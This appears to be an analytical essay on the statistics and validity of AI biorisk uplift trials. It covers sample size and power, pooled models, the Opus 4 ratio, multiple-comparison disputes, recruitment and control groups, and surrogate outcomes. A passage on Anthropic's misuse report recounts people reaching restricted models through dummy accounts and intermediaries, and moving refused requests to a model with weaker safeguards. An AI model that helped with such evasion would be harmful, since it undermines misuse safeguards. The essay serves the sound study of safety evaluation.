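The two faults reinforce each other when people take a lack of statistical significance as reassurance. A difference is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. Small trials can miss large effects, so a non-significant result may only mean that the trial was small. The newsletter article *GPT-4 Biothreat Risk is Low* said that GPT-4 posed negligible additional risk, citing OpenAI's planning trial, which had found slightly higher scores with GPT-4 but no significant differences. That conclusion assumes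 both that the uncertain difference in scores was really zero and that equal scores would mean equal danger.

Poor measurement makes the first of those errors more likely. If inconsistent grading accounts for half the variation in scores, a trial that would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect with perfectly consistent grading has only about a 51 per cent chance. Anyone who treats a non-significant result as reassuring is therefore more likely to be falsely reassured by a small trial with careless grading.

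Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 laboratory trial with only eight participants. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone had done surprisingly well on the basic tasks, and it concluded that the trial was not strong evidence either way. That conclusion was right, because if four of the eight had AI, the result could have been statistically significant only if all four succeeded and nobody in the control group did.

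Even a complete absence of successes leaves a lot open. If each person succeeds with probability p, the chance that nobody in a group of n succeeds is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest success rate that remains plausible is roughly the one that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

In the trial that Anthropic reported in April 2026, ten biologists used Claude Mythos Preview to plan a catastrophic agent, and no plan met the company's standard for concern. Even if those ten were a random sample of the people Anthropic worries about, up to 26 per cent of such people might still be able to meet that standard, at 95 per cent confidence. Lowering that limit to 1 per cent would require about 300 participants with no successes.

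### What the Active Site trial could detect

In the Active Site trial of mid-2025 models, Hong and colleagues found that four people with AI and five without it completed the core tasks. The ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore roughly compatible with AI having cut people's chance of success by three-quarters, multiplied it by more than two and a half, or had any effect in between. The interval for the difference in success rates runs from 9.9 percentage points worse with AI to 6.9 points better. If one more person with AI had finished and one fewer without it, the ratio would have been 1.23.

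The researchers had expected a much more informative result. They planned for a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect (the trial's statistical power) if 18.8 per cent of the control group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group completed the core tasks. The control group's success rate was close to what they expected for cell culture (53 per cent expected, 55.3 observed) but far lower for molecular cloning (58.5 expected, 18.4 observed) and virus production (42 expected, 11.8 observed).

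Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that, because so few people in the control group succeeded, the trial had about 36 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73 per cent power to detect an odds ratio of 3. An odds ratio of 2 here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6 to about 12.3 per cent. So if a model nearly doubled novices' success, the trial would have failed to detect the effect about 64 per cent of the time.

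Suppose someone thought beforehand that AI was equally likely to have this effect or none at all. A non-significant result has a probability of 64 per cent if the effect is real and about 95 per cent if it is not. Learning only that the result was non-significant should lower their belief in the effect from 50 to 40 per cent:

0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against a doubling, because the AI group finished slightly behind, but they do not exclude one.

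Researchers can estimate how many people they need in each group with the formula

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with AI. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided 5 per cent test, which looks for a difference in either direction, and 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power. For a rise from 6 to 12 per cent, n is about 350. The table shows how the number changes when AI doubles a different success rate.

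| Success without AI | Success with AI | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | About 2,300 |
| 6% | 12% | About 350 |
| 20% | 40% | About 80 |
| 30% | 60% | About 40 |

Active Site's trial had 153 participants and cost $1.9 million. At the same cost per participant, a trial with 350 people per group would cost almost $9 million. Showing that AI makes little difference would cost about as much. If 6 per cent of people succeed with or without AI, researchers again need about 350 per group for an 80 per cent chance that the confidence interval excludes a rise of five percentage points.

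Romero-Severson and colleagues, who ran the Los Alamos pilot, expect laboratory trials to remain too small to have much statistical power. They recommend tasks that almost nobody can complete without AI. With such tasks, a trial needs only about 40 people per group to detect a rise in the success rate from zero to 20 per cent, but it needs thousands of participants to detect a rise from 1 to 2 per cent.

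### Borrowing information from other tasks

After seeing how few people completed the core tasks, Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that combined the results of all five tasks. The model's estimate of the uplift ratio for the core tasks is 1.32, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. (A credible interval has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value, if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) For a "typical" task, the estimate is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site used the range for the core tasks when it told general readers that uplift for the average novice was probably between 0.69 and 2.4.

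The direct count puts AI users slightly behind, while the model puts them ahead. In simplified form, the model is

log-odds of success = ease of the task + skill of the person + effect of AI on that task

The statistical model assumes that the effects of AI on the five tasks come from a common distribution, so it pulls the estimate for each task towards the average. This is called partial pooling. The results for cell culture, where many people succeeded and AI users did better, therefore raise the estimate for molecular cloning, where few succeeded and AI users did slightly worse.

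Pooling results across the tasks is reasonable if there is no reason to expect AI to help more with one task than another. In this trial there was a reason, because the models gave participants usable instructions for cell culture but often gave wrong DNA sequences for cloning. The estimate for a typical task also assumes that the five tasks resemble a sample from a wider set of tasks, but Active Site chose them deliberately.

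The data provide little evidence about whether pooling was appropriate. Hong and colleagues compared how well models predicted results left out of the fitting. The pooled model scored −309.0 and the unpooled model −310.8, where closer to zero is better. Allowing for differences in skill between participants improved the pooled model's score far more, by over 50 points.

The pooled analysis uses information that the main outcome discards, since the main outcome counts someone who completed two core tasks the same as someone who completed none. But the estimate of 1.42 describes one task. Its upper limit matches that of the direct count only by coincidence, and it does not limit the uplift for a longer project. If AI multiplied the chance of passing each of three successive tasks by 1.42, it would multiply the chance of passing all three by 1.42³, or about 2.9.

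### The Opus 4 ratio

Planning trials give every participant a score, so their results do not depend on a few successes, but their groups are often tiny. In Anthropic's trial of May 2025, with 8 to 10 people per group, the control group scored 25% ± 13% and people with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% ± 13%, a ratio of 2.53. Anthropic's thresholds for this ratio were 2.8 for acceptable risk and 5 for significant additional risk.

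Holding the AI group at 63 per cent and moving the control group across its range gives

63 ÷ 38 ≈ 1.7

63 ÷ 25 ≈ 2.5

63 ÷ 12 ≈ 5.3

The ratio passes both thresholds even though the AI group has not changed. Over the same range, the ratio triples while the difference between the groups doubles, from 25 to 51 points. Ratios are unstable when the control score is low, and here 13 points is about half of the control group's score but only a fifth of the AI group's.

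The meaning of this range depends on what the ± denotes. Anthropic did not define it in its account of the trial, or when it reprinted the chart with error bars in September 2025. It could be the standard deviation (the spread of individual scores), the standard error (the typical chance error in a group's average) or the margin of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The table gives rough 95 per cent intervals for each possibility, assuming nine people per group. These intervals are somewhat too narrow for groups this small.

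| Meaning of ± | Opus 4: difference | Opus 4: ratio | Sonnet 4: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 26 to 50 points | 1.8 to 3.9 | 1.2 to 2.6 |
| 95% margin | 20 to 56 points | 1.6 to 5.4 | 1.0 to 3.6 |
| Standard error | 2 to 74 points | 1.0 with no upper limit | 0.6 with no upper limit |

The ratio has no upper limit in the last row because the control group's true average could then be close to zero.

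The interval for Opus 4 includes 2.8 whatever the ± means, so Anthropic was right that the trial could not rule out the risk. For Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic measured a ratio of 1.70 and concluded that the model did not need the stricter safeguards. The trial alone supports that conclusion only if the ± is a standard deviation, and then only narrowly. But Anthropic also relied on expert red-teaming and automated tests, in which Sonnet 4 did clearly worse than Opus 4.

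### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

Researchers who make many comparisons will probably find some significant differences by chance. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports results for five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant, which would make 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 per cent level would be 92 per cent. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. With 50 comparisons, the level would fall from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent.

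None of the differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and made no correction.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, argued that the correction was inappropriate because OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that access to GPT-4 makes people more accurate. Researchers use the correction to guard against trying many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and reporting whichever one works. Marcus thought OpenAI had probably understated the risk by accident. He added that groups of 25 were very small, and that a non-significant result could not prove that GPT-4 had no effect.

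OpenAI had made part of this case itself, writing that standard methods aim to minimise false positives, whereas a missed danger may be much worse than a false alarm when a trial is meant as a tripwire. It also said that the trial could detect only very large effects. Money and time limited the number of participants, as did safety, because every repetition exposes more people to information about biological threats.

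Marcus is right that a single main hypothesis needs no correction for multiple comparisons. However, OpenAI listed five measures without naming a main one, and choosing total accuracy after seeing the results would bring back the problem the correction is meant to solve. Some of Marcus's own evidence has the same weakness. From several tasks, he picked one on which four of 25 experts with GPT-4 reached a high score, compared with one of 25 without it. If GPT-4 had no effect, at least four of the five high scorers would still be in the GPT-4 group about 17 per cent of the time, even without selecting the task from several.

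He also noted that experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, and compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people attempted every task, so a few strong participants could have raised their group's results on all five. He proposed a larger trial of experts with one pre-registered test, which would avoid these problems.

Active Site pre-registered a main outcome, but Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several individual tasks. They argued that each task reflects a distinct skill and that a correction would be too conservative. Their only significant difference in task success was a higher rate of success at cell culture among AI users who attended regularly. Its P value (the probability of a difference at least this large if AI has no effect) was 0.025. Dividing the 5 per cent significance threshold by the four tasks they tested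 as secondary outcomes gives 0.0125, so the result would not be significant after this correction.

In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Walsh (2024) observed that without OpenAI's statistical correction, readers would have judged the chatbot a potential aid to people seeking to create biological threats. Experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher with or without the correction. A company that bases its decision on statistical significance can therefore change its conclusion by changing the correction, without learning anything new about the model.

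### More precision, further from the real outcome

Researchers can gain statistical power without recruiting more participants by choosing an outcome that more people achieve. OpenAI did this when it set a threshold for concerning scores. In principle, only an accuracy score of 10 out of 10 indicated that a participant could carry out a step successfully, but hardly anyone scored 9 or 10 on most tasks, so OpenAI focused on scores of 8 or above. This gave it more high scorers to compare, but some of them had submitted answers that would fail. Marcus objected that any such threshold is arbitrary because nobody knows how it relates to what would matter in the world.

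Measuring separate tasks can give a trial much more power than measuring completion of all of them. In Active Site's trial, people with AI were about 1.25 times as likely to succeed at cell culture. Detecting that difference with 80 per cent power would take about 200 people per group. Detecting the same ratio for completion of all the core tasks would take about 4,000, because so few people complete them. But separate tasks are, as Active Site acknowledged, "less direct proxies for end-to-end success".

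An intermediate outcome is useful only if people who reach it are about equally likely to finish with or without AI:

P(finish) = P(reach the milestone) × P(finish, having reached it)

Suppose AI raises the chance of reaching a milestone from 30 to 45 per cent but lowers the chance of finishing after reaching it from 20 to 13.3 per cent. The overall success rate is 6 per cent with or without AI, but a trial that counted only milestones would show a 1.5-fold uplift.

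Something like this may have happened in molecular cloning. Hong and colleagues reported that 22 people with AI reached the milestone, compared with 18 in the control group. Twelve of the 22 completed the task (55 per cent), compared with 14 of the 18 (78 per cent). With numbers this small, the gap could be due to chance. But perhaps AI helped some people reach the milestone who lacked the skill to go further.

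Hong and colleagues' analysis of progress through each task's steps has a related weakness. It assumes that AI multiplies the odds of getting past every step by the same factor. A lead for the AI group on the early steps, which many people completed, therefore raises the estimated effect on the final step, even in molecular cloning, where more of the control group than the AI group finished.

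## Do the participants and the comparison group match the real case?

Even a trial with thousands of participants would test volunteers and compare them with a control group whose tools the researchers chose. Nobody can recruit people who are planning an attack, so volunteers stand in for them, just as harmless laboratory work stands in for making a weapon.

### Volunteers and attackers

Active Site advertised its 2025 laboratory trial around Boston, at universities, on social media and at community events. It accepted adults with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Hong and colleagues report that 81 per cent of the 153 participants were undergraduates and that half came from biological fields. Many therefore knew some biology despite having little laboratory experience.

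*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger planning trial, in which Amazon and weapons specialists at Nemesys Insights tested an unnamed model before its release. Of the more than 7,000 people invited, 527 wrote plans for a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Participants in the biological part needed at least one college-level course in microbiology or a related subject, but could not have finished a biology degree. The nuclear part had no minimum training requirement because its scenario was about smuggling, which courses don't teach.

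Gupta and colleagues left out complete beginners because they could not act on a model's advice. They left out experts partly because experts can already plan an attack, which they thought would inflate the measured effect. But if the groups are comparable, existing skill is equally common in both and does not affect the difference between them. Experts would raise the measured effect only if AI helped them more than it helped others, which would be worth knowing. A better reason, which they also give, is that most companies use their safety frameworks to assess whether a model creates attackers who could not otherwise pose a threat.

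Motive is harder to imitate than education. Amazon's participants read a one-page profile of an attacker, with a life history and a path to radicalisation, and wrote their plans in the first person, but reading a profile doesn't make people share the attacker's goals. Active Site paid its participants by the hour, with a bonus for completing the study, and let them withdraw without penalty. They attended 37 of the 39 sessions on average, so they were motivated, but an attacker might keep going for years. This difference could bias the result in either direction. A persistent attacker may gain more from AI than a student would, by recovering from bad advice that would make the student give up, or might gain less, because they could eventually learn everything from books.

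Amazon gave participants six hours to write a plan and, to allow for the short time, told graders to imagine what a person with weeks or months could have added. Graders could rate a plan as fairly complete even if it covered the necessary steps only in brief notes. This is fairer to the participants, but part of the score then depends on graders' guesses about work that nobody did.

Volunteers also follow rules. They take safety training, keep to the laboratory's hours and, in Active Site's trial, work alone. An attacker might recruit accomplices, lie to suppliers or skip precautions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides some evidence of how people behave outside trials. It covers misuse of Claude that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological research that might have helped to develop weapons. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic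 report*, a newsletter article about the five biology cases, says that some of the researchers used dummy accounts, intermediaries or software that disguised their location to reach models they were not allowed to use. They may have had legitimate scientific aims. But no ethics committee would let a trial's participants deceive real companies in this way, so trials cannot show how much AI helps people who do.

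### Representation and extrapolation

A mismatch between volunteers and attackers can be a problem of external validity or construct validity, depending on how researchers state the result. Suppose a trial finds no uplift among Boston undergraduates. If the researchers report it that way and a company then applies the finding to violent extremists, the company has extrapolated too far, which is a problem of external validity. Reporting the result as a finding about "novice attackers" is a problem of construct validity, because the trial contained no attackers.

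The remedies differ too. Repeating the trial with older people or tradespeople would show how far the result extends. If the label is misleading, researchers need a more accurate one, or evidence that the volunteers resemble attackers in the ways that affect how useful AI is to them.

The label "novice" is especially ambiguous. In Active Site's trial it meant someone new to laboratory work, who might be studying biology and had some training in using AI. A real attacker might know no biology but have used chatbots every day for years. Amazon's equivalent term is "non-subject matter expert". In the biological part of its study, the term covers people with some relevant coursework, and in the nuclear part, people with possibly no science background. Amazon at least wrote down its criteria, so readers can see whom the label covers.

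Paskov and colleagues include participants in their definition of construct validity, but they classify recruitment problems in uplift trials only under external validity. They describe this classification as a matter of judgement. Someone who used it as a checklist for construct validity would examine the task and the control group but might not ask whom the participants represent.

### Problems reported by people who run trials

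Paskov and colleagues, a team led by RAND, listed researchers from published uplift studies and asked interviewees to suggest more. They approached 53 people and interviewed 16, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Two team members independently coded every transcript for recurring themes. Seven of the 16 studies they discussed looked at worst-case misuse, and three will probably never be published because of security or commercial concerns. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, although companies run many of the trials that influence releases. Interviews like these identify problems that researchers run into, but they don't measure how much each problem changes a result.

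The interviewees said that some people, such as attackers, are impossible to recruit and others cost too much. One interviewee who studied legal work used law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive. Researchers sometimes choose a narrower group on purpose because similar people give less variable results and may be less likely to drop out. This makes the estimates more precise, but the sample represents fewer people.

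Participants' skill with AI caused another difficulty. The interviewee from an AI company expected little uplift in someone who had never used a chatbot, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Another interviewee complained that people confuse how well users can exploit AI today with how well they will exploit a model a few years after its release. Researchers can measure participants' experience with AI beforehand and balance it across the groups, as Amazon tried to do. This makes the comparison fairer, but if few expert users volunteer, the trial still cannot show what such users would achieve.

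The models may also change during a trial. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches only some participants, people in the same group receive different treatments. If it reaches everyone at once, the comparison can still be fair, but the trial measures the effect of a changing product, as Active Site's did. Interviewees wanted developers to guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study. That would keep the treatment constant, but the model might be obsolete by the time a long study ended.

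Participants nearly always know which group they are in, so their expectations of AI can affect the result, and those without it may feel disadvantaged and give up. Amazon gave its model a false name, FarSite, to hide who had made it, and its staff deleted phrases such as "the LLM told me" from plans before grading, but participants still knew they were using AI. This is a problem for researchers who want to isolate the value of the model's advice. But attackers also know when they are using AI, so any confidence it gives them is part of its real effect.

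Making volunteers more like attackers can create new problems. A large prize for success would make their motivation more like a determined attacker's, but it would also give the control group a reason to cheat. In Active Site's trial, four of the 76 people in the control group admitted occasionally using AI, and excluding them did not change any conclusion. A large prize might have led more people to cheat and fewer to admit it.

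### Averages and rare cases

A trial reports the average effect on its participants, but an attack needs only one person or group to succeed. Paskov and colleagues warn that policy often depends on rare or hostile behaviour, which an average can hide.

Imagine 1,000 people, of whom only the ablest 1 per cent have any chance of completing a difficult project. AI raises the chance for those ten people from 10 to 40 per cent and does nothing for the other 990. The expected number of successes rises from one to four:

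10 × 0.1 = 1

10 × 0.4 = 4

The average effect is tiny, because it is spread over everyone:

0.01 × 30 points + 0.99 × 0 points = 0.3 percentage points

Suppose researchers draw 76 people at random from this population, the size of Active Site's control group, and give them AI. The group would contain 0.76 able people on average, with a 47 per cent chance of containing none. There is about a 74 per cent chance that nobody in the group succeeds, even though AI has quadrupled the number of successes in the population. To detect the effect with 80 per cent power, the researchers would need about 4,300 people in each group.

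If researchers could identify the most able 1 per cent in advance, they would need only about 30 people per group. But they would have to screen around 6,000 people to fill the groups, using a test that predicts who can benefit.

Hong and colleagues looked for signs that AI had helped some kinds of people more than others, but only in cell culture, because too few people completed the harder tasks. People who scored higher on a test of nonverbal reasoning tended to do better, with odds ratios of 1.95 in the control group and 1.84 in the AI group. These similar ratios suggest that ability mattered but AI did not help able people more. Experience with biology or language models made no clear difference to the effect of AI either. These results are mildly reassuring about cell culture, which more than half the control group managed. They provide little evidence about tasks that only exceptional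 people complete, where AI is most likely to help some people much more than others.

AI might also raise the average mainly by helping the weakest participants through the early steps of a project that they will never finish. If researchers publish the full spread of results, and not just the average, readers can more easily tell whether the strongest or the weakest participants gained most.

### Novices or people with training?

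Many safety thresholds are about people with little expertise. Anthropic's CB-1 category, as R&D World describes it, covers models that could help someone with a basic technical background make chemical or biological weapons. Some people who work on biosecurity think this is the wrong group to watch. A trained biologist knows what to ask and can recognise a bad answer, so trained people will probably benefit from a new model before novices do. By the time a trial detects uplift among novices, trained people may have had dangerous help for years. Training was also common among past attackers. Aum Shinrikyo had scientists with graduate degrees, and a senior US biodefence researcher probably sent the anthrax letters of 2001.

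The main reply is that there are far more novices. Suppose a project has five steps. A trained person has a 90 per cent chance of passing each of four steps and a 10 per cent chance of passing the fifth. A novice has a 10 per cent chance at every step. AI can raise a 10 per cent chance to 50 per cent. Suppose also that a country has 100 million people, including 100,000 trained biologists, and that one person in a million would attempt an attack. That gives about 100 novice attackers and 0.1 trained ones.

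| AI's help | Chance for a trained person | Chance for a novice | Expected successes, trained | Expected successes, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6% | 0.001% | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| One difficult step | 33% | 0.005% | 0.033 | 0.005 |
| Every difficult step | 33% | 3.1% | 0.033 | 3.1 |

When AI helps with a single step, it multiplies both novices' and trained people's chances of success by five, but nearly all the added danger comes from trained people. When it helps with every step, novices become the larger threat because there are so many of them. So the argument for watching trained people is strongest while models remove only some obstacles. The numbers are invented, and the answer changes if trained people are more or less willing to attack, or could do more damage. But the example shows why an uplift ratio alone is a poor guide to which group matters.

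Another reply is that people with training may already be able to do much of the work, so AI may save them time without making anything new possible. Jia and colleagues also argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills. If so, novices may be nearly as capable of it as trained people.

The evidence does not settle whether experts or novices gain more from AI. In OpenAI's 2024 planning trial, experts gained more than students, but the gains were not statistically significant. In the benchmark study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI usually outscored experts, but no experts used AI, so the study cannot compare the two groups' gains.

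Anthropic judges uplift differently for different groups of users. In June 2026 it wrote that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. It wrote that Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, gave limited uplift to people who otherwise lacked the ability to develop weapons, but it was unsure how much the model might speed up people with expertise.

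All five biology cases in Anthropic's misuse report involved scientists. This seems to support the case for watching trained people, but the company chose its most notable cases, and a scientist's detailed project is more likely to look notable than a novice's vague questions. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar whom Gounder quotes, cautioned that nobody could tell from the cases whether the research was connected to a weapons programme.

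Trials with experts would provide better evidence. Righetti, writing for METR, wants researchers to start piloting them now, even though experts are hard to recruit. Experts also vary more in skill than novices do. A recent PhD and a professor with 20 years of virology experience are both experts, so if the groups are small, chance could easily put most of the skill in one group.

Researchers can reduce this problem by having each expert complete one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order. If σ² is the variance of individual scores and ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores, the variance of the estimated effect is

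2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ m

for m people who each do both tasks, compared with

2σ² ÷ n

for two separate groups of n. With a correlation of 0.8, ten experts who do both tasks give as precise an answer as 100 experts split into two groups. The tasks have to be equally hard, however, and lessons from AI may carry over, as in any study that alternates between the two conditions. In a laboratory, each person might also need months to do both.

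### What does "without AI" mean?

Researchers have to decide what the control group may use. Active Site's control group had no AI, not even the summaries that search engines show above their results, and Amazon's had a traditional search engine. Outside a trial, people can get AI summaries without asking for them, so a control group without any AI has something like the internet of several years ago.

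This comparison is sensible for measuring what AI as a whole has changed, but measuring what one new model adds requires a different control group. Suppose 15 per cent of people with the new model complete a task. The table shows invented results for three possible control groups.

| The control group has | Success without the new model | Uplift ratio | What the ratio measures |
|---|---|---|---|
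| Search with all AI removed | 5% | 3.0 | The effect of AI as a whole |
| Ordinary search with AI summaries | 8% | 1.9 | The advantage over everyday tools |
| An older model that anyone can use | 12% | 1.25 | The advantage over existing AI |

All three ratios are correct, and the new model is equally helpful in each case. Paskov and colleagues treat the choice of control group as a question of construct validity because a control group can fail to represent the alternative researchers have in mind. Some studies give the control group access to human experts, which tests whether AI can do better than a knowledgeable adviser.

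Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large change, which one interviewee called a "boiling frog" problem. If five models in a row each have an uplift ratio of 1.25 over the one before, the last has a ratio of 1.25⁵, or about 3.1, over the original tools, even though no single step looked alarming. Researchers can guard against this by keeping one group on a fixed set of older tools. That comparison may still drift over the years, because people used to AI may become worse at working without it, which would make AI look more useful.

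The groups being compared also need equal time. Amazon measured uplift in two ways. It compared people who used the model from the start with people who had only a search engine, and it had some of the search-engine group return for a second day to revise their plans with the model. It required both comparisons to show a significant improvement of at least 10 per cent of a measure's range, and reported that only the radiological part of the study met its criteria. But nobody revised a plan for a second day without the model, so the second comparison combines the effect of AI with the effect of four more hours and a night to think. A group that returned and used only the search engine would have separated the two effects.

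Researchers could make both groups more realistic by letting everyone email specialists, post on forums and ask friends, as ordinary people can. The chatbot would still be the only planned difference between the groups. But it would be harder to keep AI help from the control group, because people who answer forum questions may have asked a chatbot.

Some users who can't get help from one model would realistically turn to another. Gounder reports that when Claude refused a request from one group of researchers, they took it to a different model with weaker safeguards. Anthropic did not say whether that model answered. If it did, a trial that compared Claude with a search engine would have overstated what Claude could add for them.

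## Can a substitute outcome be validated if the real one must never occur?

Medical researchers also often measure substitutes, called surrogate outcomes, because the outcomes that matter to patients, such as death, can take years to observe. They have learned to check a surrogate before relying on it, and one heart trial shows why.

People who have had a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce frequent extra beats. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress these beats, so doctors hoped they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested this in the late 1980s. It first tried the drugs on patients, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats a drug had suppressed to either that drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo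 (3.5 per cent). The drugs more than doubled the death rate, although they had improved the surrogate outcome, the number of extra beats, in every patient in the comparison.

### What medicine requires of a surrogate

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, proposed a strict definition. Researchers should call something a surrogate only if a valid test of whether a treatment affects it is also a valid test of whether the treatment affects the true outcome. If T is the true outcome, S is the surrogate and Z is the treatment a person receives, Prentice's two main conditions are, in simplified form:

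Capture: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

Prediction: P(T | S) ≠ P(T)

Capture means that among patients with the same surrogate result, risk does not depend on which treatment they had. Prediction means that risk varies with the surrogate result. Capture failed for the heart drugs because they affected deaths in some way that the extra beats did not reflect.

Prentice's main example is breast cancer screening, where researchers wanted to use diagnoses of advanced cancer as a surrogate for deaths. For these diagnoses to capture screening's effect on deaths, screened and unscreened women with an advanced diagnosis must die at the same rate, and so must screened and unscreened women without one. The definition of "advanced" therefore has to be broad enough that the cancers it leaves out are almost harmless, but narrow enough that screening no longer affects survival among the women it includes. Researchers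 can check whether a definition works if they have data on both diagnoses and deaths.

In a laboratory trial, S might be completing the core tasks and T a successful attack. Capture would require that AI make no further difference to the chance of such an attack, whether or not someone has completed the tasks. That is hard to believe, because the same chatbot would be available for every later step. In the simple model from earlier, ΔD = aΔY + ΔR, capture roughly means that ΔR is zero, and prediction means that a is nonzero.

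A strong correlation between a substitute outcome and the real one is not enough to validate the substitute. At a forum recorded in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011), the statistician Thomas Fleming gave an example from kidney failure. In a trial of a drug that raises the red blood cell count, patients whose count was ten points higher had a 30 per cent lower risk of death. A high dose raised the count by almost ten points more than the standard dose, so deaths were expected to fall by at least a quarter, but they rose by 30 per cent.

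Test scores could mislead in the same way. Virologists outscore novices on virology questions and are also better in the laboratory. But novices given AI by Zhang and colleagues outscored virologists on one such test, and nobody would expect those novices to outperform virologists in the laboratory. For this reason, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, a checklist for people planning medical trials, distinguishes two kinds of evidence: that patients with better surrogate results have better outcomes, and that treatments that improve the surrogate more also improve the outcome more.

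Fleming describes several ways in which surrogates fail. The last column of the table gives a possible counterpart for each in an uplift trial.

| Why the surrogate fails | Medical case | Possible counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| It accompanies the outcome but does not cause it | Mothers with more of a certain immune cell pass on HIV less often, but raising the number with a drug does not help | AI makes plans longer and more detailed, as experts' plans are, without making them workable |
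| The treatment works by another route | Gamma-interferon cut serious infections by 70 per cent in children with an immune disorder, but had no effect on the measure of bacterial killing | AI helps someone to obtain equipment, which the trial supplied |
| The treatment has a separate effect on the outcome | The heart drugs suppressed extra beats but raised deaths | AI improves a person's technique but makes them careless about secrecy |
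| The surrogate worked for an earlier treatment but not for a new one | Cholesterol levels predicted the benefits of statins, but torcetrapib improved cholesterol and raised deaths | A task that suits chatbots gives the wrong answer for AI that operates laboratory robots |

A poor surrogate can understate a treatment's effect as well as exaggerate it. If the researchers testing gamma-interferon had relied on bacterial killing, as they first planned, they would have dismissed a treatment that worked.

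### Why nobody can run this check on an attack

Doctors discovered these failures because someone eventually counted deaths or infections. To validate a surrogate properly, researchers need many trials that recorded both the surrogate and the real outcome. Fleming cites a combined analysis of 18 randomised trials in colon cancer, which found that treatments that were better at preventing recurrence also extended life more. No such trials exist for biological attacks, and none must ever be run.

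Real attacks could not provide the missing evidence. There have been few of them, and the best-known cases predate chatbots. SecureBio's essay *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* points out that even an attack in which someone had used AI might not be conclusive. The first such attackers would probably be almost capable already, and with no control group, investigators would struggle to establish that they could not have succeeded without AI.

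Fleming also remarks that surrogates "tend to work best where you need them the least". The return of colon cancer is a good surrogate for death because death follows so soon after, but this also means that using it saves researchers little time. Uplift trials face a harsher version of this trade-off, because a laboratory task that more closely resembles making a weapon would be a better surrogate, but people should be less willing to run it.

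Even a validated task might not stay valid. Prentice defined a surrogate only in relation to particular treatments. For example, blood pressure may be a good surrogate for heart disease when researchers compare drugs that lower blood pressure, but probably not when they compare drugs that lower cholesterol. A new AI model may likewise help people in ways that its predecessors did not.

### Software, where the final outcome is visible

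In some fields, researchers can measure AI's effect on the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 programmers who use GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared each programmer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the programmer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three, from the earliest stage of the work to the last.

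| Measure | Output with AI as a multiple of output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent. Eastwood writes in *AI boosts worker productivity*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, that the release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they cannot release software themselves.

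Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. People still had to review, test and polish the code, and AI had not sped up that work as much. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so extra code is a poor replacement for the human work that follows it.

Releases may not be the final outcome either. In four large app marketplaces, the researchers found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. The additional apps may have been poor, or users may need longer to find them, but the researchers could not tell which from the data.

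The study was not a randomised trial, although the researchers found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before they adopted the tools. If its estimates are about right, anyone who had measured only commits would have greatly overestimated the effect on finished software. A fixed discount could not have corrected the error, because the ratio between the two effects varied by tool. Autocomplete raised lines of code by 228 per cent and releases by 10 per cent, a ratio of about 23 to 1. Agents working alongside programmers raised them by 741 and 20 per cent, a ratio of 37 to 1. The tool with the larger effect on code also had the larger effect on releases, as it should if code is a good surrogate, but two tools are far too few to establish that pattern.

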